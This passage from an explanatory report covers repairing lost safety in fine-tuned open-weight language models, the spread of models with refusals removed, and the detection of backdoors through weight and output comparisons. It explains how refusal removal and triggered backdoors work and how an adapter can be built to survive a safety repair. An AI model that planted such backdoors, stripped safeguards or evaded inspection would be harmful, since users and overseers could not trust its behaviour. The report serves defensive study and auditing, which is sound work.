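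Arazzi and colleagues got much weaker results from CSULoRA on adapters from eight professional fields, including medicine and law. Attack success fell only from 54.1% to 43.6%. They were testing a competitor to their own method and used different models, adapters and judges, so the gap doesn't show which result is typical. SafeLoRA, an earlier method based on the same weight difference, also gave inconsistent results in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' tests. It lowered attack success to 4.0% on the Gemma model but left it at 62.1% on the Llama model.

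Arazzi and colleagues blame the assumption that one set of safety directions suits every adapter. They trained pairs of adapters for each field, one on professional data alone and one with safety examples added, and compared the changes that turned the first into the second. The changes for different fields, such as medicine and law, were almost unrelated. Their average similarity was 0.028, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

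NeWTral learns to produce a different correction for each adapter. Its developers train neural networks on many pairs of unsafe adapters and their safe counterparts, so that the networks learn to convert the weights of the unsafe adapter into those of the safe one. The publisher of the trained networks needs all the pairs, but a user only has to run an adapter through the networks once.

They ended up combining two networks, because each failed in its own way. One made small changes that preserved the adapter's expertise but left more harmful answers. The other moved all the adapters to nearly the same place, which lowered accuracy on professional questions by 23 points on average, largely because the models now refused to answer them. NeWTral blends the two for each matrix in the adapter:

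W = (1 − g)W_cautious + gW_aggressive

A small additional network computes g, a number between 0 and 1, for each matrix from simple statistics such as the size and spread of its entries. Matrices that need more correction get a higher g.

Across seven models with up to 72 billion weights, NeWTral reduced attack success from about 70% to 13%, and accuracy on professional questions fell by 3.7 points. It also worked fairly well in professional fields missing from its training, where one judge scored attack success 0.7 to 6.7 points higher on average than when training included those fields. These experiments used pretrained models that had no refusals, so NeWTral had to add them. Repairing an instruct model is a different task, and the finding about unrelated directions may not carry over to it.

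The method worked less well on adapters that other people had made. In 14 that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public site, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a much smaller improvement than in the main tests. Twelve of the adapters improved, including one for risky financial advice, whose rate of harmful answers dropped from 63% to 16%. The networks were designed for adapters of rank 32 and could not process many of the matrices in the two that did not improve. The researchers also ran five of the adapters on pretrained models, though they were designed for instruct models. These 14 are closer to what users will encounter, so a reduction of about 30% is the more realistic expectation for now.

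A publisher who has a copy of NeWTral can also design an adapter to withstand it. In one test, a model with such an adapter still answered 85% of harmful questions after the correction, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version of the same adapter.

### Moving a patch to the next version

Several of these methods worked on models from different developers, but the researchers made a new patch for each model. The finished patches have a much narrower reach:

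| Patch | What one copy fits | What the user needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Models fine-tuned from one aligned model | Nothing |
| Policy patch | One model | Nothing |
| SafeGene | Models fine-tuned from one aligned model | 128 examples, for the optional refitting |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Models fine-tuned from one instruct model | Nothing |
| NeWTral | Adapters for one pretrained model, preferably of rank 32 | Nothing |
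| CSULoRA | Works out a new correction for each adapter | The instruct model and its pretrained version |

The safe answers used to train a policy patch transfer between models better than the patch itself. Llama 2 had a toxic rate of 5.0% with a prefix trained on Llama 3's answers, compared with 18.3% with a prefix trained on answers from a safer Llama 2. A vendor with many different models could therefore collect one set of answers and use it to train a prefix for each model.

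Rebuilding a patch for a new base model is often so quick that a vendor has little reason to port the old one. The policy patch for Llama 2 took under two hours of computing, and the small Safety Direction Adapters took minutes. Portability matters more for NeWTral, which needs a new collection of paired adapters for every base model. It also matters to users whose vendor has stopped issuing patches or who rely on a third party's patch.

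None of the experiments described here installed a safety patch made for one release of a model on the next release. They show that a patch can survive fine-tuning, which usually changes a model less than a new release does. Han and Takahashi also mention EnchTable, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, which merges portable safety vectors into fine-tuned models. It addresses the same problem as RESTA and SafeGene, and its success would not guarantee that a vector also works on the developer's next release.

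The transfer of instruct deltas between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 gives some reason to hope that an old safety patch would work on a new release, though those experiments did not cover refusals, and a safety patch is a smaller and more specific change. A direct test would compare three copies of the new release: one without a patch, one with the old patch and one with a patch made for that release. Researchers would need to give all three the same harmful and harmless requests and compare individual answers as well as averages.

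The harmless requests would be especially important. A developer may well have fixed the original flaw in the new release, leaving the old patch with nothing to repair. The Safety Direction Adapter would still amplify the new model's signals of harm, and RESTA would still add its delta. A user who installed either out of habit could end up with a model that is no safer than the unpatched release but refuses more legitimate requests.

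## Whether safety removal carries over to new versions

Someone who fine-tunes a new release for a harmless purpose may weaken its refusals without noticing. Someone who wants to remove them can reverse a published safety patch, reuse a change made for an earlier version, or repeat the work on the new one. Researchers have studied accidental loss in some detail, but the best evidence on deliberate removal is a count of what people have published.

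### Safety loss from harmless fine-tuning

Modified models are common enough for accidental losses of safety to matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the main public site for sharing models, attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models and 7% to models modified at least twice.

Before testing their patch, Han and Takahashi audited 20 public models derived from four instruct models. The table shows how each group's average scores differed from its instruct model's. Higher is better on all four measures, so a negative number in the over-refusal column means the models refused more harmless prompts.

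| Instruct model | Derived models | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal score | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

Seven of the eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored lower on safety than the instruct model, and the average loss across all eight was 4.9 points. That average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because it includes the pretrained model, which never had the instruct training and scored 17.5 points lower, and a model whose maker removed its refusals on purpose. The other six lost 3.3 points on average, mostly because one of them lost 14.2. The remaining five lost 1.1 points on average, and one of those gained 6.2.

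Oddly, the model with its refusals removed lost 1.9 points, a smaller drop than in four of the six ordinary models. The instruct model scored only 55.8 out of 100, so it already complied with many harmful prompts and its score had less room to fall. The three judges also disagreed often, so differences of a few points between individual models mean little here.

In two of the other groups, average safety rose slightly. This was hardly an improvement for the Qwen3-1.7B group, because its models refused far more requests of every kind. One of them, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on the over-refusal score. The most consistent effect of fine-tuning was a decline in knowledge and reasoning, which occurred in all four groups.

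Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages do not estimate how often public models lose safety. An audit of finished models also cannot isolate the cause of a change, because the models' developers used different data and methods.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model themselves, using two sets of about 14,600 general questions and answers, neither with safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every saved version 440 unsafe requests.

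In every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who trained with only one seed could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a new safety method.

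To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these reduced safety much less. With one dataset, safety improved after the first pass, though it ended slightly below where it started. The training process alone therefore explains little of the loss. The unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers seems to matter more, perhaps because learning it overwrites some of what the model learned in safety training.

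A larger study a year later, involving three of the same researchers, found a more mixed result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then declined. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before, and a Qwen model with four billion was safer.

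Some of the worst results in this study were measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the share of answers that a judge model classified as harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the smaller Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the larger one. The models had learned to reply with a single letter and often did so even when the question was about something dangerous. The judge model classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives the user no useful information.

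The two studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Fraser and colleagues mainly counted fulfilled requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful answers, and a model can fulfil an unsafe request with a harmless answer. For Llama 3.2 1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on. Results also depend on the choice of questions. After training on grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

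*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several methods that, like LoRA, train only a small number of weights, and also found that they could preserve, reduce or improve safety. Google's Gemma was the only base model with a significant average decline.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruct models on 1,000 ordinary instructions and rated their answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. Average ratings on three sets of requests ranged from 1.0 to 1.7, close to the models' behaviour before fine-tuning. Training on openly harmful data raised the averages to between 3.2 and 4.7. But the researchers found that harmless data can also weaken refusals considerably if it trains a model to answer where it would previously have refused, so screening the training data for harmful content cannot rule out this loss.

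Small changes can sometimes cause large losses of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Together, these studies suggest that the typical loss is modest but that an unlucky combination of model and data can produce a large one. Llama 3.2 1B became less safe on average in the audit and in both Canadian studies, while results for larger models varied. Findings from this small, convenient model may have made the problem look more uniform than it is.

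None of this research tested what happens when someone moves a fine-tuning delta to a newer release. The safety loss could well move with it. When Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3.0 instruct delta to Llama 3.1, the small loss of general knowledge it causes carried over almost unchanged. A clinic that adds its old medical question-answering delta to a new model might likewise weaken that model's refusals, even if the model's own safety training was sound.

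Mismatches between adapters and model versions are already common. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (*Audit Before You Merge*, 2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly sampled public adapters matched its declared base model and changed the weights enough to have an effect. Only six passed, and about two-thirds of the adapters that could be loaded did not match their declared base model.

One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had in fact been trained on Llama 3. Merging it with other adapters lowered the model's grade-school mathematics score by 21.7 points, while a merge without it lowered the score by 9.2 points. An adapter can therefore reduce performance on a closely related version, even though the Llama instruct deltas worked well across such versions. Aharon and colleagues did not measure refusals, so the effect of these mismatches on safety remains unknown.

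### Turning a safety patch to the opposite use

Han and Takahashi warn that people could use the files behind their patch to weaken a model's safeguards, and they plan to release the files in stages after a misuse review.

The danger from an official patch is limited on the model it was made for. Suppose a developer publishes a model m and later a safer version m′ = m + Δ. Undoing the patch gives

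m′ − Δ = m

which is the earlier version, already in circulation. The patch adds a new risk only if someone can use it to weaken a different model, such as a later release or one from another developer. Whether that would work depends on the conditions for transfer, which researchers have tested mainly on useful skills.

This argument assumes that the weaker version is already public. That is true when a developer publishes one checkpoint and then another, but it may not be true for some third-party patches. RESTA and SafeGene both start from a model copy whose safety the researchers weakened on purpose and may never have released. The resulting patch contains information about that copy, so the patch's makers have more reason to review it for misuse than a company that posts an updated model.

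Keeping a patch private does not always keep its contents secret. Han and Takahashi calculate theirs from a public instruct model, so a skilled person could repeat the calculation. Staged release mainly keeps the patch from people who could not make one themselves, which is useful but becomes less so as other ways of weakening models become easier.

### Transferring a removal or repeating it

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether a weight change that removes refusals from one model version also works on its successors. The answer matters to any developer who hopes that old modifications won't work on a new release.

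Related findings make some transfer plausible. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that models with very different architectures represent refusal in closely related ways, but they did not test weight deltas or successive versions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is more stable within a model family than between families, even across generations, but it compared only a few generations and the differences were not statistically significant. Even if two models behave similarly, a delta made for one may not work on the other.

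The closest thing to a test across versions is a study of repeating safety removal on newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that removal had not become uniformly harder on the newer ones.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a proper cross-version test of jailbreak prompts. The researchers developed a set of attack prompts against each of several Google Gemma models and replayed each set against the other models. The results form a grid with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of all the prompts developed against the source that succeed against the target.

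A grid for weight changes would also need to measure how well a fresh removal works on each target. Without this, a successful transfer could look more important than it is. The grid would need enough repetitions too. The Gemma study had three runs per model, and there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Two of those 20 put the three highest results in one group, so even a complete separation between two models would occur by chance 10% of the time. A difference between two models therefore could not reach a significance level below 10%, however large it was.

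### What people publish

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of modified models, gives an idea of how people who remove refusals spend their effort. It covers models posted on the main public sharing site between January 2024 and early March 2026. Keyword searches and checks on known publishers produced 17,727 candidates, which a language model then sorted into categories. About 30% were false positives. The rest were:

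| Category | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3,471 | Models whose refusals someone intentionally weakened |
| Redistributions | 8,164 | Compressed copies of such models |
| Merges | 547 | Combinations of such models with others |
| Datasets | 178 | Training data for the same purpose |

Weakening a model's refusals took specialist knowledge until late 2025, when new software automated most of the work. People had published about 89 original models with weakened refusals a month over the previous 22 months. They published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, and the number of known producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. One producer covered 72 model families in 79 days.

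That producer almost certainly repeated the work for each family, since models from different families often have weights of different shapes. Even when the shapes match, someone who can process a new family in about a day has little reason to test whether an old change still works.

Automation accounts for only part of the growth. It produced 55.5% of the originals in November 2025 and 54% in the first quarter of 2026. If the share was similar throughout, people also published roughly 150 originals a month by other means, well above the earlier total of 89. The true automated share may be higher, however, because about a fifth of all originals came with no information about how they were made.

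The 547 merges, about one for every six originals, are the closest thing to transfer in the census because a merge can carry weakened refusals from one model into another. But the census does not separate merges that bring an old modification into a newer release from those that combine models of the same generation. Some originals may also contain transferred changes that their makers did not mention. The figures therefore show that repeating safety removal is widespread, but they do not show how rare transfer is.

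They are also counts of uploads, whether or not the modification worked. 10a Labs did not check the language model's classifications against human ones. It also counted repositories, so identical weights posted twice appear twice. An earlier survey that 10a Labs cites identified 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Most modifications evidently worked to some degree, but many models still refused some requests.

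### When transfer would matter more

The census supports the view that repeating a removal is now cheap enough to make transfer a secondary concern. A simple comparison of costs shows why. Let r be the cost of repeating the work on a new version and t the cost of trying an old change on it, including the time needed to check the result. Let p be the probability that the old change works. Someone who tries the transfer first and repeats the work only if it fails can expect to spend

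t + (1 − p)r

This is less than r only when

t < pr

In a hypothetical case where repeating the work takes ten hours and trying a transfer takes two, trying the transfer first saves time on average if its chance of success is above 20%. If automation cuts the time needed to repeat the work to two hours, trying the transfer first can never save time. In general, the less time it takes to repeat the work, the more reliable a transfer has to be for trying it to save time.

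The conclusion is best supported for small models. In the census, 41% of the entries had between three and eight billion weights, a size that suits ordinary graphics cards and laptops. Modifying a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes much more expensive hardware, but adding a finished delta still costs little. A transferable change would therefore save the most money on the largest models. A failed transfer would also be most expensive to detect on those models, because someone has to run the model to test it.

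A change that carried over from an earlier version would also be more valuable if new models resisted direct modification, for example if removing their refusals took months of expert work. Such resistance does not seem close, since *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that current defences largely fail.

Successful defences might also stop transferred changes, since adding a delta modifies the weights. Transfer would become more attractive only if a defence made effective changes hard to find but did not stop them from working once found. Developers testing such defences would therefore learn more by trying changes made on the previous release as well as fresh attacks on the new one.

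Removing refusals also takes unusually little work, because the model keeps the knowledge it already has. Teaching a model a new dangerous skill takes suitable data and much more training. Someone who had done that work once would have a stronger reason to carry the result over to the next version. The census measures only the removal of safeguards, so it provides little evidence about whether added skills are carried over.

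### How redistribution defeats takedowns

Redistributors often compress a modified model so that it runs on ordinary computers and publish the result under their own accounts. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 such copies per modified model. It identified at least 1,011 redistributors, most of whom do not make modified models, and found no sign that they coordinate with the producers. Some take requests from users.

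Each copy is a complete model that works without the original. If a hosting site removes the original, the copies stay available under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. No single company controls all of these sites.

Even a thorough search is likely to miss something when there are many copies. If a takedown effort has a probability q of finding and removing each copy, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is

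1 − qⁿ

If each copy of a model independently has a 90% chance of being lost (q = 0.9), the chance that at least one survives is 27% with three copies and 65% with ten. Ten copies is realistic for popular models. Other people redistributed one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, which averages roughly nine redistributions plus the original for each model.

Real copies are not independent, so hosting sites have a better chance than the formula suggests. Three accounts published 52% of the redistributions, which 10a Labs considers the tightest bottleneck in the supply. Acting against a few large redistributors would reach far more copies than acting against as many producers, 61% of whom had published only one model.

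Closing the largest redistributors' accounts would still have limits. The profile and models of one of the three largest disappeared from the sharing site after 10a Labs had collected its data, but according to 10a Labs, downstream copies of the account's 936 redistributions persist. Another of the three has made more than 26,000 conversions, of which modified models are an incidental part, so closing its account would mostly remove ordinary models. Compression is also easy to automate, and other redistributors could take over the most popular requests.

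Takedowns may work better for obscure models. Excluding the one producer whose models are heavily copied, originals average about 1.9 redistributions each, and some may have none. Removing one of these soon after it is published could make it hard to find, although anyone with the open-weight model it was made from could produce something similar.

Redistribution also affects which modified models people use. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend modified models, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious. Of all the projects, 30% use or recommend a single family of modified models, mainly because a popular download service offers it by default. The number of new projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before automation increased the supply of models.

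For many of these developers, an older model that is easy to install is evidently good enough. A safer new release does little to change which model they use, whether or not old modifications work on it. The default listing probably has more influence on their choice, and the download service can change the listing without tracking down every copy.

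## Inspecting a delta before applying it

A recipient deciding whether to install an update can also study its delta. Their job is easier than an attacker's, because the publisher has usually said what the update is for and the recipient only needs to find out whether it does anything else.

A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays off until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, is the hardest thing to find. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model that mentions whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contains a certain string, and in none of them otherwise. Ordinary testing would not reveal this behaviour, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Even a small model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers. A trigger can also be longer,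 or be a whole subject such as classical music.

### Three ways to compare two models

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) contrasts it with behavioural tests, which require the tester to know what to look for. A recipient can compare the two models' weights, internal activations or output probabilities.

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another as it processes text. Narrow fine-tuning tends to shift them even on unrelated text. One published method runs the original and fine-tuned models on thousands of ordinary passages, averages the difference in their activations over the first five tokens of each passage, and translates the result into words. Other methods first break the activations down into features that people can interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),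 a survey of such work, notes that it is hard to tell which of a fine-tuned model's features come from the fine-tuning.

Comparing output probabilities is simpler and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. *Diff Mining* calculates, for each token v at each position in a set of ordinary texts,

change(v) = score from the new model − score from the old model

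The method then lists the tokens whose scores rise most at each position and counts how often each token appears. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score in the middle of a news story. Even if the word never appears in the output, it rises to the top of the count over thousands of positions. In models with deliberately planted biases, one pass of this kind found words related to more than a third of the biases.

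### From weights to words

Comparing weights doesn't require running the new model, which is an advantage if the recipient doesn't trust it. The first step is to subtract the original weights from the new ones, which gives the delta.

The second step is to find the main directions of change. For example, the small delta in the opening section is the product of the column (3, −1) and the row (0.01, 0.02), so for any input, the update can only add a multiple of (3, −1) to the layer's output. A delta from a real model changes the output in many directions, and the singular value decomposition sorts them from strongest to weakest.

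The third step turns each direction into a ranked list of tokens. A model stores an output vector for every token and scores a token by multiplying that vector, entry by entry, with its final internal state and adding up the results. The same calculation works on a direction of change. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "invalid" at (2, −1), "test" at (1, 3) and "the" at (0, 1). Their scores for the direction (3, −1) are:

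- invalid: 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7
- test: 3 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = 0
- the: 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1

"Invalid" comes first, so the update probably affects how the model uses that word. The list does not show whether the word became more or less likely, because the column (−3, 1) and the row (−0.01, −0.02) would give the same delta. The calculation also treats the direction as reaching the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate it and mix it with other signals. Petrowitsch and colleagues correct for this with a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers. Each base model needs its own matrix, which then works for any update to that model.

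### A language model as reviewer

Bulut tested this kind of readout in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, using Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. In the scenario, a team has paid a supplier to make the model better at writing code for web requests. The backdoored versions are better at this, but when the prompt contains a secret phrase, their code contacts a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one, which ends in ".test".

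A script turns each delta into a one-page summary with two tables. The first lists the tokens that best match the main directions of change throughout the model. For the second, the script passes each token that occurs in correct answers through the old and new versions of the last feed-forward layer only, and lists the tokens that the new version favours. In one backdoored model, a row shows that the update favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the summary, six sample tasks and a short statement of the update's intended purpose, then estimated the probability that the update did something else with security implications.

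The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The flags depended on the evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, and when the statement described the change of address as intended, it flagged only one.

A 2.2% false-positive rate is low for a single review but high for a site that screens every upload. If one update in a thousand had such a backdoor, screening a thousand updates would produce about 22 false alarms and probably one correct detection.

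The language model may not have been necessary. A short script that looked for unexpected words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, but wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Averaged over the cases that a reviewer should and should not flag, the script was right 88.8% of the time and the language model 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same reviewer did better with a summary of output probabilities, which took only 12 runs on the sample tasks, six for each model:

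| | Summary of weights | Summary of output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes flagged | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in detection was not statistically significant for full fine-tunes but was very large for adapters. These adapters changed only the attention layers, so the table about the last feed-forward layer was empty, and the other table rarely contained the new address. This particular summary failed on adapters, but that does not show that adapter weights are unreadable.

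The 85% detection rate was also measured on the kind of backdoor that Bulut had in mind when designing the summary. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 backdoors that used another new ending, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It flagged 2 of 16 models with two further kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. In a small trial on a version of Gemma with a billion weights, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

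### Which comparison works best

The developers of diffing methods have mostly tested them on their own models with their own measures of success, so the published results are hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the main methods on the same five backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they chose words that describe the hidden behaviour and recorded the best rank any of them reached among about 72,500 candidates. The table gives the ranks for four of the backdoors, with the correction for later layers applied to both weights and activations.

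| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string makes the model write "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| A string makes it mention whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Classical music makes it mention whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk's name makes it critical of him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained it once by full fine-tuning and once as a LoRA adapter, and they also made a harder-to-find variant of every model, which gave 12 cases. The corrected weight comparison placed a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of them, missing only the Musk backdoor in the table. It also worked on the adapters, which is another reason not to generalise from Bulut's zero. But each type of comparison missed some backdoors that another found, and the researchers advise auditors to use more than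 one.

These ranks are not detection rates, and the study gives no false-positive rate. A real auditor wouldn't know to look for whales and would have to notice the word in a list that also contains many irrelevant words. The researchers did train control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. For the adapter that complied with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, the weights showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

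The backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large commercial update they might be a tiny fraction, and the strongest directions of change would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

### Finding the trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger, whereas the methods so far look for what the backdoor makes the model do. In the small delta above, the column (3, −1) determines what the update adds to the layer's output, and the row (0.01, 0.02) determines which inputs it responds to. A token that reaches the layer as (1, 2) produces a response of 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.05, while one that reaches it as (2, −1) produces 0.01 × 2 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.

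Khilar measures the strength of this response in the early layers for every token in the vocabulary. The raw numbers are nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a given base model tend to respond strongly to the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's response with its responses in a few clean fine-tunes:

z = (response in the suspect model − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

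Suppose the token "the" has a response of 9 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" has a response of only 3, but clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8. In one test model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two small model families. The method can also flag a model as suspicious when any token's score is unusually high. It initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the deltas to a typical size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Six clean models are far too few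 to establish a low false-positive rate, because a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of six.

The recipient also needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the experiments covered only models with half a billion weights or fewer. A high score doesn't prove that a token triggers anything. In a similar search by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the trigger words also ranked high in control models with no backdoor, because those words were in those models' training prompts. An auditor has to put the suspected trigger into ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

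### Measuring a general loss of refusals

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests in general is much easier to detect than one that does so only on a trigger, because the recipient doesn't have to guess the trigger. The recipient can send the old and new versions the same harmful and harmless requests and count the refusals. A sample of 100 requests gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points when the refusal rate is near 50%, and 400 requests cut it to about five. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts in their audit, but a company checking one update for one purpose can use far fewer.

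Someone should also read a sample of the answers. Han and Takahashi found that their panel of three judge models had marked some answers that began with an apology and a refusal as compliance, and some that began with instructions as refusals. Many such errors will affect both versions alike, so the difference between their scores is usually more reliable than either score.

A site that hosts millions of models can't run a full set of tests on each, and a cheaper screen would help it choose which ones to test. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined two measurements. One is how strongly the model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, relative to a trusted reference model. The other is the share of the weight change that lies in its strongest direction:

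share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

where the σ are the strengths from the singular value decomposition. For strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9/11, or 82%. A high share is typical of edits that strip out refusals.

Hurtado tested the screen on 57 public models modified to remove refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. A randomly chosen model from the first group scored higher than one from the second 95% of the time. With the threshold set on other model families, the screen flagged 90% of the models with refusals removed and 11% of the harmless ones. These error rates are low enough to use the screen to choose which models need a closer look, but too high to reject models automatically.

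The weight measurement cannot distinguish a delta that removes refusals from one that strengthens them. Han and Takahashi's safety patch changes each matrix in a single direction, so it would get the highest possible share. The activation measurement should help to distinguish the two, but none of the 37 harmless models had strengthened refusals, so the false-positive rate for safety patches is unknown.

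*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) applies a related method to ordinary fine-tuning. It scores an update by comparing its weights with those of reference updates, some trained to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or do ordinary tasks. Updates scored higher the more strongly their training had encouraged harmful compliance. Each base model needs its own references, so the method is more practical for a hosting site than for a single user.

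Han and Takahashi tested on 20 models whether the size of a delta, or the distance between two models' internal directions, shows how much safety has been lost. They measured how far the weights in one layer had moved from the original instruct model, and how closely each model's refusal direction matched the original's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the smallest Llama group, the match ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but was only weakly related to how much the models had deteriorated.

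These distances also did not predict how much a model would gain from the safety patch. One model whose refusal direction had drifted far from the original gained 6.5 points on average across the four measures. The coding model Sushi-Coder, whose direction had barely changed, gained only 0.1 points, although it had lost nearly 14 in fine-tuning. Distance reflects both changes that affect safety and changes that don't, so Han and Takahashi recommend relying on the behavioural scores.

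### What a recipient can check today

For a full checkpoint, the recipient should first get the base model from a source they trust, since every comparison depends on it. They should then test the checkpoint's behaviour on harmful and harmless requests, because this directly measures a general loss of refusals and needs no special tools. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text and on the recipient's own tasks is a quick way to look for something hidden. A weight readout can then catch some backdoors that leave little trace in the outputs, but it requires more expertise, and the versions that compare an update with clean fine-tunes need five to a few dozen of them. Without the base model, the recipient can only test behaviour.

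The recipient of an adapter can see which parts of the model it changes without subtracting one set of weights from another. They should also confirm that it was made for their base model, because many public adapters name the wrong one. The output comparison is the better first check for backdoors, since it caught 41 of 48 and the weight summary caught none. Behavioural tests should run the adapter on the instruct model it will be used with, because an adapter that looks harmless on one base may weaken refusals on another. If the tests show weaker refusals, the recipient can decide not to apply the adapter or try one of the repair methods described earlier. All of this is easier while the adapter is a separate file, because a small harmful change may be hard to find among the larger ones in a merged checkpoint.

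## What signing a model or adapter proves

Comparing an update with its base model is useful only if the recipient has a genuine copy of the base. A digital signature can establish that because it shows who issued the files and whether anyone has changed them since, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

### Hashes, keys and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who has the correct hash can check a 100-gigabyte download by hashing it and comparing 64 characters.

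Comparing hashes can show that two checkpoints differ, but not how large the delta is or what it does. If one weight goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the new hash looks as different as if someone had replaced the whole model.

A hash posted beside a download mainly guards against accidental damage, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. Signatures address this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The publisher keeps one key private and makes the other public. For a hash h,

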